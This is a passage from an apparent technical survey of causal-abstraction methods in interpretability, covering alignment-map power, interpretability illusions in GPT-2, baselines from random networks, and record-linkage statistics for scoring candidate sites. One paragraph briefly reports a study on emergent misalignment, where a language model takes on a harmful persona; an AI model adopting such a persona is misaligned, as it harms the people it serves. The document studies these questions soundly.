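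The same thing happens in language models, for example on indirect object identification, the name-completion task from the GPT-2 circuit searches. The causal model has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB (John and Mary, then John gives something to Mary) or ABBA (John and Mary, then Mary gives something to John). The causal model outputs B for ABAB and A for ABBA. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and let the map use half of the layer's dimensions.

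Only the two larger models learned the task, but the RevNet could align the algorithm with all four. With random weights, the IIA was 100% at every size. The two smaller models had a lower IIA after full training than before it. The team suspects that their activations become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which would make it harder for the map to extract information about the input. That fits the proof, which requires that the map can identify the input but not that the model can do the task.

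For the 410-million-parameter model, the team also repeated the search at checkpoints saved during training. The model starts to learn the task around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 layers | Nearly perfect from the random weights onward |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Mostly the same, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect as training advances |
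| Rotation | Rises along with the model's own accuracy, and is close to perfect only at the end |

Training therefore makes the variable easier to extract, so a simpler map is enough. A researcher who tried only the eight-layer RevNet would see no change.

The results of these searches also depend on how long they run. On the smallest random model, the map's training loss hardly moved between steps 4,000 and 6,000, then dropped suddenly. Someone who stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that the random model contained no match. In one of five other training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the team found no good alignment even though the model had learned the task. They suspect that the map needed more tuning.

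### The dilemma

If researchers allow only rotations, a high score can be informative, because a rotation can't compute much of the algorithm itself. But they are then assuming the linear representation hypothesis, that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace. If the network stores a variable another way, DAS may miss it, and researchers may wrongly conclude that it isn't there. If they allow every map, they won't miss the variable, but they will also find it in networks that don't use it. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A moderately powerful map is a possible compromise, but there is no principled way to decide how powerful it should be.

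How much this matters in practice depends on how often networks store variables non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear "onion" layout, but it reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable this way. Sutter and colleagues count the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, as evidence against linearity. That seems a weak example for this purpose, because a circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate, so DAS with k = 2 could find it.

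However, the lack of examples is only modest evidence for the linear hypothesis, since most searches so far have used linear maps and would have missed anything else. Some researchers do try non-linear maps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition to locate causal variables in language models, in which participants submitted a map, its inverse and the coordinates that carry the variable. One non-linear entry had average scores from 70 to 95, depending on the model and the variable. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what the same kind of map scores on an untrained copy of the model.

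### Possible ways out

The simplest response is to restrict the map to linear functions, and the networks with known algorithms support doing so. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this choice as a version of the bias-variance trade-off in statistics. The class of explanations needs to be broad enough to include one that fits well, but not so flexible that many different ones do.

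Linear maps can also give misleading matches. In the Pythia experiments, a rotation sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy on the task, so the rotation may have learned part of the task itself. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove a related theorem for invertible linear maps. Suppose one direction in a layer separates the inputs by some feature and another direction controls the output. If the inputs are separated well enough, a linear map can connect the two directions and make the feature appear to control the output, even if the network never uses the feature that way. Under stricter assumptions, a rotation can do the same. With a nearly rotational map trained on a language model, the team made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to determine whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule.

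A researcher could accept powerful maps but penalize their complexity. The Pythia results make this appealing, because the trained model needs a much simpler map than the random one. But the theory doesn't determine how large the penalty should be. If a rotation scores 90% and a two-layer RevNet scores 98%, the theory gives no way to decide which is the better account of the network. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same debate about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. Some proposed reporting accuracy and complexity side by side, and others proposed measuring how briefly one can describe the labels with the probe's help, but neither solution won general acceptance.

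**Testing on new inputs.** The map in the proof is a lookup table, so it should fail on inputs that aren't in the table. The language model experiments had used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names could appear in both. When Sutter and colleagues also kept the names separate, they found no alignment in the random 410-million-parameter model, even with the complex maps. In the trained model, the RevNet still scored 100% and the rotation did reasonably well.

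This is probably the most useful of the responses, but it doesn't catch every map that passes without help from the network. Such a map can either memorize the inputs or learn to compare the objects itself. New inputs expose memorization, but a map that has learned the comparison will pass on them too. In hierarchical equality, the test objects were also new, and the maps still reached over 80% on random networks. The test is also easier to pass when the two sets of inputs are similar, as the overlapping names show.

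Researchers can also use outside theory to rule out some hypotheses before they search. A position paper, *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argues that linguistics can provide explicit, falsifiable constraints on alignment maps. For example, in languages with vowel harmony, the vowels in a word have to match in certain respects, so switching the relevant feature on or off inside a model should change later vowels as the rule predicts. Extra predictions give a false match more chances to fail. The theorem still applies, though, because a sufficiently powerful map can satisfy any set of predictions that a causal model makes. Many tasks also have no established theory.

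### The score where there is no match

Whichever of these responses a researcher chooses, the score of a match means little until one knows what the same search scores where no match exists. A random network is the easiest place to find out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. (Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.) The researcher makes B copies of the network with random weights and runs the whole search on each. If r of the copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

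$$p = \frac{1 + r}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The random copies need the same map, the same amount of training and the same kind of test inputs as the real network, because otherwise a difference in scores could come from the search. Sutter and colleagues' results show how much the comparison can change what a score means.

| Search with a RevNet | Trained network | Random weights |
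|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality, first layer | Nearly 100% | Over 80% |
| Choosing the right name, names seen in training | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| Choosing the right name, new names | 100% | No alignment found |

The trained networks score almost the same in all three rows, but only the last row is good evidence that the match comes from training, and the middle row is no evidence of it.

*PhysSAE* (2026) tests whether networks trained to solve differential equations have learned particular physical concepts. For a baseline, it runs the same analysis on five untrained networks and on networks trained on other equations, and it counts a result only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of these scores. Shuffling a concept's values across points in space and time would have been easier to compute, but every smooth concept easily beat that baseline. This is because shuffling destroys the concept's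 smoothness, while even an untrained network computes smooth functions.

A random network also can't show which of two algorithms a trained network uses, because scoring higher than it shows only that training made a difference. The networks with known algorithms provide a better comparison. With a rotation, the wrong algorithm scored about 0.65 in one network and 0.75 in the other, while a site with no effect would have scored only 0.50. An IIA of 0.75 on a similar network would therefore be poor evidence for either algorithm. With a RevNet, the wrong algorithm scored about as well as the right one, so even a perfect score couldn't show which one the network used. Training networks with known algorithms for comparison is easy for small tasks but much harder for a language model.

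A schema matcher who could combine columns freely would similarly need to check how well the best combination agrees with a column known to have no counterpart. The classical score in record linkage already includes such a comparison with unrelated records.

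## Subspaces that change the output but may not be used

Even when the alignment map is limited to rotations, several matches can fit equally well. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that a direction can pass every interchange intervention even though the network doesn't seem to use it. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several developers of DAS, argued that such directions are a normal feature of distributed codes.

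### Two sites with a perfect score

The dispute began with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is

$$y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5. Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. A researcher can also swap along the mixed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The base's coordinate in that direction is 1/√2 and the source's is 5/√2, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 again. Both swaps produce the source's output for any two numbers, so both sites have an IIA of 1.00 for the variable x.

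A swap works only if the site's value differs between base and source and the output responds to that value. The third unit meets both conditions alone, while the mixed direction combines two units that each meet one. The first unit varies with x but doesn't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The second can affect the output but is dormant, because it is 0 on every input. Swapping either unit alone doesn't change the output, but swapping along their sum turns a difference in the first unit into a change in the second. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the swap creates a path from x to the output that the network doesn't normally use.

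They also acknowledge another interpretation, in which the sum and the difference of the first two units both carry x and their effects on the output normally cancel. Swapping only the sum breaks the cancellation. The arithmetic is the same under both interpretations, so we can't tell from the example alone whether the mixed direction is unused, or used but cancelled.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

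Makelov and colleagues looked for the pattern in GPT-2 small, on the name-completion task. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second. They pass this information to later heads through the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. The MLP in layer 8, a block of 3,072 neurons, seemed to contribute little, but DAS found a direction in its activations that appeared to carry the same information.

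To test it, the team split the direction into a part that the block's output weights ignore and a part that they can read. The weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so they ignore at least 2,304 dimensions. For comparison, the team did the same with a DAS direction in the residual stream, where the "readable" part is what the three main heads that use the information can read. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone on average, and above 100% it is reversed.

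| What is swapped | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its readable part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its ignored part | 0% | 13.9% |
| All activations at this location | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the ignored part barely changes the effect of the residual-stream direction, but it eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in the MLP when they used 100 dimensions instead of one. The effect was 62%, and it fell to 17% when they separated the ignored and readable parts. They also trained DAS on an MLP with random weights and found a direction with an even stronger effect than the one in the trained MLP. The direction therefore seems to depend more on the block's position in the model than on what the block has learned. They expect to find such a direction in most MLP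 blocks that lie between two components exchanging information through the residual stream.

### The reply

Wu and colleagues objected that the third unit of the small network also fails this test. The output depends on activations only along (0, 2, 1). The part of the third unit's direction that lies along this vector is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Putting this shortened vector into the swap formula leaves 20% of the effect, so the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation leaves 40% for the mixed direction, so by this measure the supposed illusion is a better site than the third unit.

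However, the result depends on using a shortened vector. A swap replaces a coordinate fully only if the vector has length 1. After rescaling to length 1, both readable parts become the same direction, (0, 2, 1)/√5, and swapping along it gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the third unit look worse, but in this network it restores the full effect. With only one readable direction, the test can't distinguish between the two sites. It is more informative in GPT-2, whose MLP has 768 readable dimensions. Wu and colleagues themselves report that the original code did rescale.

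Their broader argument is more persuasive. Earlier layers determine the directions in which activations vary, and later layers determine which directions have an effect. These two sets of directions need not match, so even a variable that the network uses will usually have an ignored part. Finding one is therefore not evidence of an illusion. But this doesn't explain why the MLP direction depends on its ignored part so much more than the residual-stream direction does.

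Wu and colleagues also doubted that there was much to explain. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, and they would count 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They warned that a percentage reduction can look large when the initial preference is tiny, but GPT-2 initially prefers the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a 46.7% reduction on the logarithmic scale leaves roughly 6 to 1. Several heads record the position, so one component could matter without changing the answer by itself.

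A second experiment in the original paper is more open to criticism. Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that changed a recalled fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and removing the ignored part of these directions eliminated the effect. But they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the direction could have memorized the pair, and that success supports only an uninteresting causal model, "return the source's answer".

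When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. So the two groups agree on where to look for the name's position, and disagree mainly about what to call the MLP direction. Atticus Geiger, who had co-written the reply, is also an author of the published conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

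### Activations outside the normal range

The mixed swap sets the second unit to 2, a value it never has on a real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that such departures are common. Three popular methods, including a version of DAS, all produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones. This is hard to avoid. For example, if natural activations fill a disc, combining the horizontal position of one point with the vertical position of another can give a point outside it.

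Some departures from natural activations are harmless. Swapping the third unit in the small network gives (1, 0, 5), which never occurs naturally because the first and third units are always equal. The output doesn't depend on the first unit, so the mismatch doesn't affect it. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being made. A departure that has no effect on later layers doesn't matter for a claim about the output, but it may matter for a claim about what individual units do.

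Other departures produce the expected answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. In one of their examples, a network answers "A" when the sum of three hidden units is above 0, and otherwise "B". The units are never negative. On real A inputs, only the first or second unit is active, and the third is always 0. If a researcher adds the average difference between A and B activations to a B input, the answer changes to A. But for one of the two B inputs, the first two units stay at 0 and the whole sum of 0.5 comes from the third. The experiment seems to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognizes A, but the answer changed because of a unit that the network doesn't use to recognize A.

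Tests can also miss the side effects. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third answer, C, and a context value that can trigger it. Normally, no context value below 1 triggers C. After the same change, the network answers A when the value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of the alignment map. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the variable values the swap should produce, and penalize the swapped activations' distance from this average. In a synthetic task, training on the penalty alone reduced the distance between swapped and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA rose slightly, from 0.997 to 0.9988. The resulting maps also worked better on classes they hadn't seen. In a 7-billion-parameter language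 model, adding a small penalty to the usual objective reduced the distance without lowering IIA. But the penalty doesn't distinguish harmless departures from misleading ones, and a smaller distance doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

### Testing for hidden pathways

A swapped activation's distance from the nearest natural activation is a poor guide to whether the swap is misleading. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways do nothing on the test prompts, but a swap can activate them. Switching the pathways off shows which successful swaps relied on them. On the task of choosing "he" or "she", distance identified these swaps worse than guessing, because they tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine successes did.

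A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen held later neurons within the ranges they have in normal runs with the same answer and measured how much of the effect disappeared. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. First projecting the activity onto nearby natural activations helped in most of these cases.

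DAS readily uses such pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with planted pathways that the test could detect, 81–100% of its successful swaps on the "he" or "she" task worked mainly through them. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% in one setting, where the team had prevented DAS from using the main directions of variation. All these swaps were in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had recommended working, so the low rates don't show that misleading directions are rare in MLPs.

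Another warning sign is when swapping part of a site has more effect than swapping the whole site, as in GPT-2's MLP. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping everything at the site. So if one part's effect exceeds the whole, the other parts must have a combined effect in the opposite direction. They attribute most of the excess to the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead, most of the excess disappeared. An excess alone doesn't make a site illusory, though, since the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also had more effect than the whole (140.7% compared with 123.6%).

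Some researchers now report such checks routinely. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the direction and length of activations before and after each intervention with their natural variation. Liu and Chen's results suggest that this comparison offers only limited reassurance. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags unusual activations and labels them harmless if the effect is small and pernicious if it is large. This rule would probably label the third-unit swap pernicious too, since the swap moves activations outside their natural range and has a large effect.

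### Which checks break the tie

The small network has another perfect site. Natural activations vary along (1, 0, 1)/√2, and swapping along this data direction gives (5, 0, 5), which are exactly the activations for x = 5. The table compares all three sites, again with a base of 1 and a source of 5.

| Check | Third unit | Mixed direction | Data direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output after the swap | 5 | 5 | 5 |
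| Output after swapping all three units | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Output after swapping only the readable part, rescaled | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Distance to the nearest natural activations | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Output if the second unit is held at 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Output if the source's first unit is set to 1 before the swap | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Comparing the part with the whole and removing the ignored part both leave the sites tied. Distance and the penalty from Grant and colleagues both favor the data direction over the other two sites, even though half of it is a unit the output ignores. Distance also ranks the mixed direction above the third unit, in line with Liu and Chen's finding. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that share as little information as possible, which would also favor the data direction, because nothing varies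 outside it.

Swapping the third unit and the mixed direction together gives (3, 2, 5) and an output of 9. If both were redundant copies of x, the output would have been 5, so a researcher can't report them as copies, but the result doesn't show which one to keep. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues more generally that swapping a single site can't show whether its effect carries over to natural activations, and recommends running the interventions that such a swap leaves out.

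The last two rows do separate the sites. Holding the second unit at its normal value rules out the mixed direction. Changing the source's first unit leaves the source's output at 5, so the value copied from a good site shouldn't change either. Only the third unit passes this test.

But both checks assume that the units are the right coordinates. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the hidden layer can turn the mixed direction into an ordinary unit carrying x. Swapping the original third unit then activates a coordinate that is normally 0, so the two sites trade roles. They concede that the distinction is artificial in this network. In GPT-2, a comparable change of coordinates would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which they argue is unnatural because a model's components have different enough functions. Any of the three sites can be used to control the output, but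 a researcher who claims that the network uses a particular one also has to defend the choice of coordinates.

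## Linking records with a third answer for unclear pairs

A researcher studying a large network may have dozens of candidate sites and only a few imperfect tests, and so needs a rule for combining the results. Fellegi and Sunter (1969) derived such a rule in *A Theory for Record Linkage*. It sorts pairs of records into the links, possible links and non-links introduced earlier.

### The likelihood ratio

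An entry in the comparison vector, written γ, can be simple ("the surnames agree") or detailed ("the surnames agree and both are Brown"). Two probabilities determine how much a vector counts as evidence:

$$m(\gamma) = P(\gamma \mid \text{same person}), \qquad u(\gamma) = P(\gamma \mid \text{different people}).$$

Their ratio, $R = m(\gamma)/u(\gamma)$, measures how strongly the vector indicates a match. Suppose birth years agree in 95% of matching pairs (the rest have clerical errors) and in 2% of non-matching pairs. The ratio is then 0.95/0.02 = 47.5 for agreement and 0.05/0.98, or about 0.05, for disagreement.

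Ten yes-or-no fields give 1,024 possible vectors, too many to estimate one by one. Fellegi and Sunter therefore group related fields, such as the parts of an address, and assume that agreement in one group is independent of agreement in the others, both among matching pairs and among non-matching pairs. The ratios of the groups can then be multiplied.

### Two thresholds and an optimality theorem

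The user chooses two error rates. The rate μ is the share of non-matching pairs that the rule may link by mistake, and λ is the share of matching pairs that it may reject.

1. Sort all possible comparison vectors from the highest ratio to the lowest.
2. Starting at the top, mark vectors as links and add up their u probabilities until the sum reaches μ.
3. Starting at the bottom, mark vectors as non-links and add up their m probabilities until the sum reaches λ.
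4. Mark the remaining vectors as possible links.

The ratios at the two stopping points are the thresholds. If adding a vector would push a sum past its allowed error rate, the rule randomizes the decision for that vector to meet the error rate exactly. If the user tolerates enough error, the two lists meet and no pairs are left as possible links.

Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same comparisons and error rates leaves fewer pairs undecided. Each vector marked as a link settles some of the matching pairs but adds its u to a total that cannot exceed μ. Marking the vectors with the highest ratios first therefore settles the most matching pairs within that limit. The same reasoning applies to marking non-links, starting with the lowest ratios.

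The theorem assumes that m and u are correct. It covers only the comparisons the user chose, so comparing another field might give better results. It also treats each pair separately, which can produce links that contradict each other.

Nor does it promise that a link is probably right, because μ is a share of the non-matching pairs and says nothing directly about the links. With the two files of a thousand people described earlier, a μ of 0.1% allows about a thousand false links, as many as there can be true matches. Fellegi and Sunter point out that their proof never uses the overall share of matches. To find the probability that a particular pair matches, one needs that share, here called π. Bayes' rule then gives

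$$P(\text{match} \mid \gamma) = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + 1 - \pi}.$$

### Estimating m and u without known matches

A researcher with a sample of pairs already sorted into matches and non-matches could count how often each field agrees. Usually no such sample exists, so Fellegi and Sunter offer two alternatives.

One method uses outside knowledge of how common each value is. If a share p of the people in both files have a certain surname, the probability that two records both show it is about p if they belong to the same person and about p² if they belong to different people. The ratio of the first probability to the second is about 1/p, which is 100 for a surname that one person in a hundred has and 10,000 for one that one person in ten thousand has. A missing surname has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't count for or against a match.

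The other alternative uses only the files. Three yes-or-no fields give eight patterns of agreement, and a computer can calculate the fraction of record pairs with each pattern. These fractions add up to 1, so they give seven independent equations for seven unknowns: an m and a u for each field, and the share of matches. If the independence assumption holds, one can solve for all seven.

With more fields, researchers generally use the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. It starts from a guess, calculates each pair's probability of being a match, re-estimates m and u from those probabilities, and repeats. But the two groups it finds may not be matches and non-matches. Winkler (1993) reports in *Matching and Record Linkage* that EM tends to separate pairs that share an address from pairs that don't, which groups husbands and wives with the true matches. Winkler got better results by using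 three groups: matches, non-matches at the same address, and non-matches at different addresses.

The u probabilities are easier to estimate. Almost all pairs are non-matches, so the rate at which a field agrees across all pairs is close to its u.

### Clerical review

Clerks review the possible links and sometimes have to contact a listed business to settle a case. This is expensive, so the theorem minimizes the number of undecided pairs.

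Winkler compares two attempts to remove duplicates from the six million records behind the US Census of Agriculture. The 1987 program used improvised rules, while the 1992 program used the Fellegi–Sunter model and handled typing errors better.

| | 1987 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates found by computer | 6.6% | 12.8% |
| Records sent to clerks | 28.9% | 19.7% |
| Hours of clerical work | 14,000 | 6,500 |
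| Further duplicates found by clerks | 7.5% | 8.1% |

The number of possible links can also reveal problems in the data. During the 1990 population census, clerical review suddenly increased in three regions. Winkler (2011) reports in *Machine Learning and Record Linkage* that two typists had found a way around the checks on year of birth, so nobody could use age to compare the records they had typed.

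### An example with 48 candidate sites

The rule also applies to networks if each pair is one high-level variable and one candidate site, and the comparison vector records which tests the site passed. The probabilities in this example are invented for illustration.

Suppose a researcher has 48 candidate sites for a variable, exactly one of which is right, and tests each for sensitivity, invariance, and accuracy on an unseen family of counterfactuals. The unseen family consists of base and source pairs of a kind not used to find the site. A site passes a test if it scores above a cutoff set in advance.

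| Test | m (right site passes) | u (wrong site passes) | Ratio if passed | Ratio if failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.75 | 0.06 |
| Invariance | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 0.13 |
| Unseen family | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.00 | 0.11 |

The invariance test has a high u, meaning that non-matching sites often pass it, because a site with no effect on the output always passes. Passing is therefore weak evidence of a match, although failing counts strongly against a site.

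If the tests are independent, a site that passes all three has a ratio of 4.75 × 1.58 × 9, or about 68. The next table applies the rule to all eight patterns, with μ = 2% and λ = 1.2%.

| Sensitivity | Invariance | Unseen family | m | u | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | pass | 0.812 | 0.012 | 68 | link |
| pass | fail | pass | 0.043 | 0.008 | 5.3 | link |
| fail | pass | pass | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.89 | possible link |
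| pass | pass | fail | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.84 | possible link |
| fail | fail | pass | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.07 | non-link |
| pass | fail | fail | 0.005 | 0.072 | 0.07 | non-link |
| fail | pass | fail | 0.005 | 0.432 | 0.01 | non-link |
| fail | fail | fail | 0.0003 | 0.288 | 0.001 | non-link |

A site with a ratio of 68 has a probability of only about 0.59 of being the right one, because it started as one of 48. Its prior odds were 1 to 47, so its posterior odds are 68/47. Counting sites gives the same answer. The right site passes all three tests with a probability of 0.81, and an average of 47 × 0.012 = 0.56 of the wrong sites also pass. A site with the second pattern in the table also counts as a link, but its probability of being the right one is only about 0.10.

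The probability that a site passing every test is the right match depends heavily on the number of candidates. It is 0.88 with 10 candidates and 0.06 with 1,000. With 48 candidates, it drops from 0.59 to 0.42 if there is only a 50% chance that any of them is right.

These figures use only the site's own results, but when exactly one site is right, the other sites' results matter too. If two sites pass every test, neither can have a probability above 0.5 of being the right one. Methods that match whole files at once account for this.

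A site that passes sensitivity and invariance but fails on the unseen family has a ratio of about 0.84. This result is about as likely for a wrong site as for the right one, so it barely changes the odds. The verdict is "possible link", which means only that the tests didn't settle the matter. The site's probability is still only about 0.02.

A researcher who wants the verdict to reflect the number of candidates can use losses instead of error rates. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* describes a method, proposed by Tepping in 1968, in which the user assigns a loss to each verdict and picks the one with the lowest expected loss. Suppose a wrong link or a missed one has a loss of 10 and further review has a loss of 1. For the site with a probability of 0.59, the expected loss is 4.1 for linking and 5.9 for rejecting, so review is best. For the site with a probability of 0.02, rejecting is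 best. Linking is best only when the probability is above 0.9. The first site would reach that level by passing one more independent test as good as the unseen family, which would raise its probability from 0.59 to 0.93.

Whether a site passed a test can be uncertain. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that researchers often report scores like IIA as a single number while checking results as they come in and changing what they test. Under a standard bound in the paper, a researcher needs 738 pairs to estimate a score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, if that number is fixed in advance. Asiaee also gives wider intervals that remain valid under repeated checking. Another method lets a researcher test more of the kinds of pairs that fail, then reweights the results so the score still reflects the original mix of pairs. This method seems well suited to reviewing a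 possible link. If the interval for a score includes the cutoff, the researcher could treat the result like a missing surname, with a ratio of 1.

### Where u and m could come from

To estimate u, a researcher needs sites that are known to be wrong. Random subspaces are the easiest to get, but they may lead to an underestimate of u. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a subspace thought to carry a harmful persona from a language model during training, and compared this with removing a random subspace of the same size. Removing the random subspace reduced misbehavior by only 0.7%. But that subspace also captured much less of the model's activity, so the comparison can't show whether the persona subspace is special or whether removing any heavily used subspace would have a similar effect. The control was also a single random draw, so it doesn't show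 how much results vary between random subspaces.

The size of the random sites also matters. Mahale's GPT-2 circuits gave less consistent conclusions than random circuits overall, but more consistent ones among circuits of the same size, with disagreement in 27% of cases compared with about 40% for random circuits. Random sites should therefore have the same number of dimensions as the candidate, and preferably account for a similar share of the activations' variance.

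Untrained networks are another source, and powerful alignment maps can score very highly on them. The result depends on what the researcher leaves intact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests re-randomizing a single block, rotating a layer's activations at random or using partly trained checkpoints, each of which tests something different. In one experiment, small classifiers read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's layers far better than chance, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 randomized copies of the model.

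The most useful wrong sites are probably near misses, such as a site for a closely related variable. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) used this kind of comparison in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They built ten simulated systems with accepted explanations, introduced errors into the explanations, and checked which of more than thirty measures detected them. Only causal measures did so reliably, and only if they included interventions on the variables that the explanation left out. This suggests adding a fourth test, in which the researcher swaps everything outside the site and checks whether the explanation still predicts the output.

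Estimating m is harder because it requires sites known to be right. Record linkage has methods that work without labels, but they are little help here, since with one right site among 48 the estimate would depend on a single case. EM might also separate early layers from late ones instead of right sites from wrong ones.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to make networks with a known structure: compiling a program into a network's weights, or training chosen parts of a network to carry chosen variables, as Sutter and colleagues did. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) explain that compiled networks are a poor substitute for real ones because most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and it never stores several features in overlapping directions. They instead trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits,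 and penalized them if any part outside the circuit affected the output.

These networks are more realistic, but they create a different problem for estimating m. Gupta and colleagues trained them until interchange interventions on the planted parts succeeded 100% of the time. The right site therefore passes such tests by construction, so its pass rate is little evidence of how often it would pass in a network that developed the variable without being trained to. The networks are better suited to measuring how often a search finds the planted site.

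These networks also take time to train. Most of the InterpBench models needed one to eight hours on one GPU, but Mueller and colleagues spent 70 hours on an H100 for a single six-layer model. If the right site passed a test in 19 of 20 such networks, the 95% confidence interval for m would still extend from about 0.75 to nearly 1.

An error in m has little effect on a site that passes. If the true m for the unseen family were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the ratio for passing would drop only from 9 to 7. But the ratio for failing would triple, from 0.11 to 0.33, and the site that fails only this test would go from 0.84 to 2.5. A poor estimate of m therefore mainly affects which sites are rejected. An error in u matters more for acceptance, since doubling a test's u halves the ratio for passing it.

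### Dependent tests

Multiplying the three ratios, as in the example, is valid only if the tests are independent among right sites and among wrong ones. In a real network they probably aren't. A site for a closely related variable could pass the sensitivity and unseen-family tests for the same reason. Suppose half of the wrong sites that pass the first two tests also pass the third, instead of one in ten. Then u for passing all three rises from 0.012 to 0.06, the ratio falls from 68 to about 14, and the probability falls from 0.59 to 0.22.

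Record linkage has the same problem with people who share a household. A husband and wife, for example, agree on surname, street, house number and telephone number all because they live together. Winkler reports that dependence between agreements on different fields in census data was moderate among matches but dramatic among non-matches.

Fellegi and Sunter expected their rule to work well despite dependence as long as the files contained enough identifying information. A 2019 comparison described in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* partly supports them. It found that modeling the dependence improved matching when the fields were weak but made little difference when they were strong.

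When the independence assumption fails, the order of the pairs may be more reliable than the error rates. In *Proposed Improvement in Computer Matching Techniques*, Belin tested the rule on a 1986 trial census in Los Angeles. False links made up 6.02% of all links when the requested false-match rate was 1%, and 4.97% when it was 0.1%. Belin attributes this gap between requested and observed rates to the independence assumption. Part of the gap may also come from comparing two different rates, since Belin counted errors as a share of the links, while the requested rate, μ, is a share of the non-matching pairs.

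Record linkage has several remedies for dependence, and some of them suit networks well.

| Remedy in record linkage | Use for sites |
|---|---|
| Group related fields and estimate their joint probability | Works well, because three tests have only eight patterns, and a researcher can count them on many wrong sites |
| Drop a field that overlaps with another | Easy, but loses whatever the test added |
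| Add interaction terms to the statistical model | Needs known matches, because three tests give only seven equations and the independent model already uses them all |
| Calibrate on earlier files with known matches | Needs networks with planted variables that resemble the network under study |

*Analysis of Linked Files* also lists ways to test the independence assumption. With enough wrong sites, a researcher could check this assumption by comparing the share of those sites that pass all three tests with the product of the three separate pass rates.

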